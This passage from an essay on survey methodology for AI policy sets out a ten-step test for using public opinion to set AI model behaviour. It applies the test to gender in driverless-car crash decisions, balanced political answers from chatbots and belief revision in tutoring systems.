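| 5. Retest the same people | Some answers express no stable view | Correcting for slips reverses the majority, or opinion keeps moving one way | Ghafouri and colleagues; Keswani and colleagues |
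| 6. Replicate in a probability sample of the people affected | Volunteers may differ from everyone else | The majority disappears, or people who didn't respond could plausibly reverse it | Arrow and colleagues |
| 7. Compare with real choices, or state that none exist | People may not do what they say | A feature has the opposite effect in real choices | Arrow and colleagues; Johnston and colleagues |
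| 8. Show participants the derived rule and its effects | People who judged single cases have not judged a rule | Most participants reject the rule | Bell and colleagues for the rule; showing effects is new |
| 9. Report disagreement | An average can hide the people who bear the cost | The group that bears most of the cost opposes the rule | Arrow and colleagues for reporting; the signal is new |
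| 10. Set a review date | Opinions, laws and models change | The date passes without a review | New |

Developers should write down what would count as a failure before they collect any answers. Otherwise they can excuse or enforce a failure depending on whether they like the results.

The option to ignore a feature needs to state what the system will do instead, because support for ignoring age depended heavily on the alternative. Arrow and colleagues suggest sorting people's reasons for declining to answer into indifference, a need for more time or information, a wish for some other way of deciding, and boredom. The third is especially useful for AI, because someone who thinks a legislature should settle the question has given a clear answer about who should decide, and a developer who records it as missing data would lose that answer.

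A researcher can test the reversed frame by asking half of the respondents whether a model should be allowed to do something and the other half whether it should be forbidden. The panel noted that people are less willing to "forbid" an action than to "not allow" it, though the two mean the same thing. If 58% would not allow a kind of reply but only 45% would forbid it, the researcher has not found a majority for a ban.

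A retest works best with three rounds, because two can't show whether people on one side give mistaken answers more often than people on the other. Three rounds can show this if people who share a view make mistakes at similar rates. If random mistakes are the only reason answers change, about as many people will switch from yes to no as from no to yes, so a large imbalance suggests that opinion has shifted. Keswani and colleagues also repeated the same pairs of patients within each session, which helps distinguish a mistake made within the hour from a change of mind over several days.

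Even very good surveys rarely get answers from more than 80% of the sample, according to Arrow and colleagues. If 80% respond and 70% of them favor a rule, at least 0.80 × 0.70 = 56% of the whole sample favors it, even if everyone who didn't respond opposes it. If only half respond, the guaranteed share falls to 35%. The researcher then needs other evidence that the half who didn't respond are similar to the half who did, for instance from comparing people who answered at once with people who needed several reminders.

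Bell and colleagues offer a simple way to show people the rule. They showed 51 people two sets of principles for an AI system and asked which they preferred for themselves and which for governing AI across the United States. Both questions matter because someone may want an assistant that flatters them but not want everyone else to have one. A developer would also describe each rule's effects, including the bad ones, and present the choice as a vote.

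### Matching the evidence to the use

Few surveys will pass all ten steps, and many uses don't require it. The evidence should be stronger when a mistake would do more harm and be harder to undo. The scale below is a new proposal, although the panel's "starting point" was a similar limit.

| Use of the answers | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Raising a question for experts or the public | A clear statement of the decision, the exact wording and a description of who answered |
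| Diagnosing a model | Also a disregard option, a second format, a reversed frame and a report of disagreement |
| Setting a default that users can change | Also a retest, a sample of the people affected, their approval of the rule and a review date |
| Fixing a rule that users cannot change | All ten steps, and a decision by a body with authority over the people affected |

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale report that people finished the PRISM survey, about 20 questions, in a median of 13 minutes. Answers given this quickly can reveal a concern that the developer had missed, but a developer shouldn't turn them directly into a rule.

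A developer can use a diagnosis to find where a model differs from people, but not to decide which of them is right. Hitzig and colleagues take this view of their own rubrics, warning that a higher score is not always better, because the criteria reflect the biases of the people who wrote them.

A default needs less evidence than a fixed rule because users can correct it. The developer can also learn from their choices by giving two defaults to randomly chosen groups and counting how many people switch. If 30% leave the first default and 5% leave the second, users' actual choices favor the second. But the lower standard only applies when the user bears most of the effects. If other people bear them, the behavior needs as much evidence as a fixed rule, even if the user can change it.

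### Gender in crash decisions

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a driverless car may take gender into account when it cannot avoid hitting somebody. In Germany the law already forbids this, so the procedure ends at the second step. In a country without such a law, the regulator might treat the public's answers as evidence of what people would accept.

A rule to save women fails at the third step, because majority support for it disappeared once Bigman and Gray offered equal treatment as an option. A rule to ignore gender does much better, with at least 89% support under every wording tested.

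Random slips would only have made the majority for ignoring gender look smaller than it is. If 92.6% of respondents favor ignoring gender, they are a majority of the whole sample whenever more than 54% respond. A more serious worry is that people may have chosen equal treatment because it makes them look good. A secret ballot, which Arrow and colleagues proposed for testing whether people were trying to please an interviewer, would help check this.

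This evidence is enough to diagnose a model, so a developer can treat a preference for sparing women as a defect, even though the Moral Machine's visitors shared it. The surveys alone do not yet justify setting a rule, because researchers would still have to retest people, draw a probability sample, and show participants a complete rule that states what the car does instead. The regulator can set a rule without waiting for that research, because equality before the law and all three moral theories that Savulescu and colleagues consulted support ignoring gender, and no survey with a fair set of options contradicts this.

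### A default for political content

Hitzig and colleagues give the example of a user asking a chatbot whether universal basic income would help the US economy. In the full list of criteria, presenting the arguments on each side has a positive average rating, while taking a clear, one-sided stance has a negative one. The short list keeps the criterion on presenting pros and cons and drops the one on taking a one-sided stance.

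These averages point towards a balanced default, but they don't show how many people hold each view. The developer could ask people to choose between a balanced answer, a one-sided answer and having the model first ask the user which they want. The survey should leave out whether a particular trial of basic income reduced employment, because that is a factual question.

The developer can reverse the frame by showing half of the participants a speech for a left-wing candidate and the other half the same kind of speech for a right-wing one. If people approve of the speech only when it helps their own side, they have not endorsed a general rule that models may write campaign speeches. The developer should check for this partisan pattern separately in each country, because a worldwide average could hide it.

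A balanced answer would be a good default if it passed these tests and the retest, since a user who wants the case for one side can ask for it. Until then, OpenAI's 2025 rankings are strong enough to raise the question and to help diagnose a model, but the choice of default is mostly the company's own decision.

Voters who receive messages tailored to their group can't change the setting, unlike the person who orders the messages. Many of OpenAI's participants wanted more tailored content, but support from a majority of users would not be enough to allow such messages. The sample would have to represent voters, and the survey would have to describe what happens when a campaign sends a million different messages.

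### A belief-revision rule

Vasileiou and colleagues found that people faced with a contradiction usually changed the general rule and kept the particular belief. A developer might want a system to do the same. The first step is to separate two decisions that this finding could inform.

If the developer is deciding what the system itself should believe, the question is mostly factual, so the second step removes it from the survey. The developer should instead choose the most accurate method.

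People's answers are the right evidence for deciding how a tutoring system should predict a student's beliefs, but the existing answers don't yet meet the standard. Researchers still need to collect answers in a second format, with explanations that cast doubt on the particular belief, which might well reverse the majority. They also need to give students the options of doubting a statement or disbelieving the new information.

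Real behavior is easy to observe in tutoring, unlike in a crash, because the tutor can check its predictions against the student's later answers. Each student can also see and correct the tutor's record of what she believes. The developer can therefore use "assume that she has added an exception" as a provisional default while collecting these answers and corrections. A nationally representative sample would add little, since the tutor needs to understand its own students.

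### Who decides when a survey fails

A critic could object that these standards favor developers. A model has to respond somehow when someone asks for a political speech, and if the company rejects the survey as unreliable, its own staff decide how. Nobody has retested the staff's opinions or checked whether they hold when the framing of the question is reversed, so a flawed survey of a thousand people may still be better than the views of twenty employees.

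The Exxon Valdez dispute shows how serious this objection is. If courts had refused to hear any survey evidence, passive-use losses would in practice have counted as zero, and the company that spilled the oil would have gained. Arrow and colleagues rejected the claim that surveys contain no useful information and said that a survey need not meet every guideline.

The scale of uses is meant to prevent the same outcome. Developers can still use a survey that fails the retest to identify a question or help diagnose a model. If users bear the effects and the developer has no better reason to choose either option, weak evidence of what people want is a good reason to choose the default they seem to prefer.

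But a developer that follows a bad survey is still making the decision itself. As the question about gender showed, whoever writes the response options can sometimes determine which view gets a majority. A company that chooses the prompts, the options and the averaging method can get much of what it wanted and present it as the public's choice, whereas staff who openly decide a question themselves at least have to defend the decision.

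Developers should meet the same burden of proof when they rely on their own judgment as when they rely on scenario data. They should publish the rule, the reason for it, the evidence against it and a date for reviewing it. They should also show the rule to the people it affects and report how many reject it. A company that demands a probability sample before allowing something the public wants should not accept a poll of volunteers as support for something it already planned to do.

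The panel could rely on two opposing parties to check each other. AI companies could imitate this by asking critics, or groups that a rule is likely to burden, to approve the questions and failure signals before the survey starts, and by giving them the data afterwards. This would not fully answer the objection, because the company would still choose which critics to invite and could ignore the result. For rules that users can't change, only a law or a regulator can take that power away from the company.
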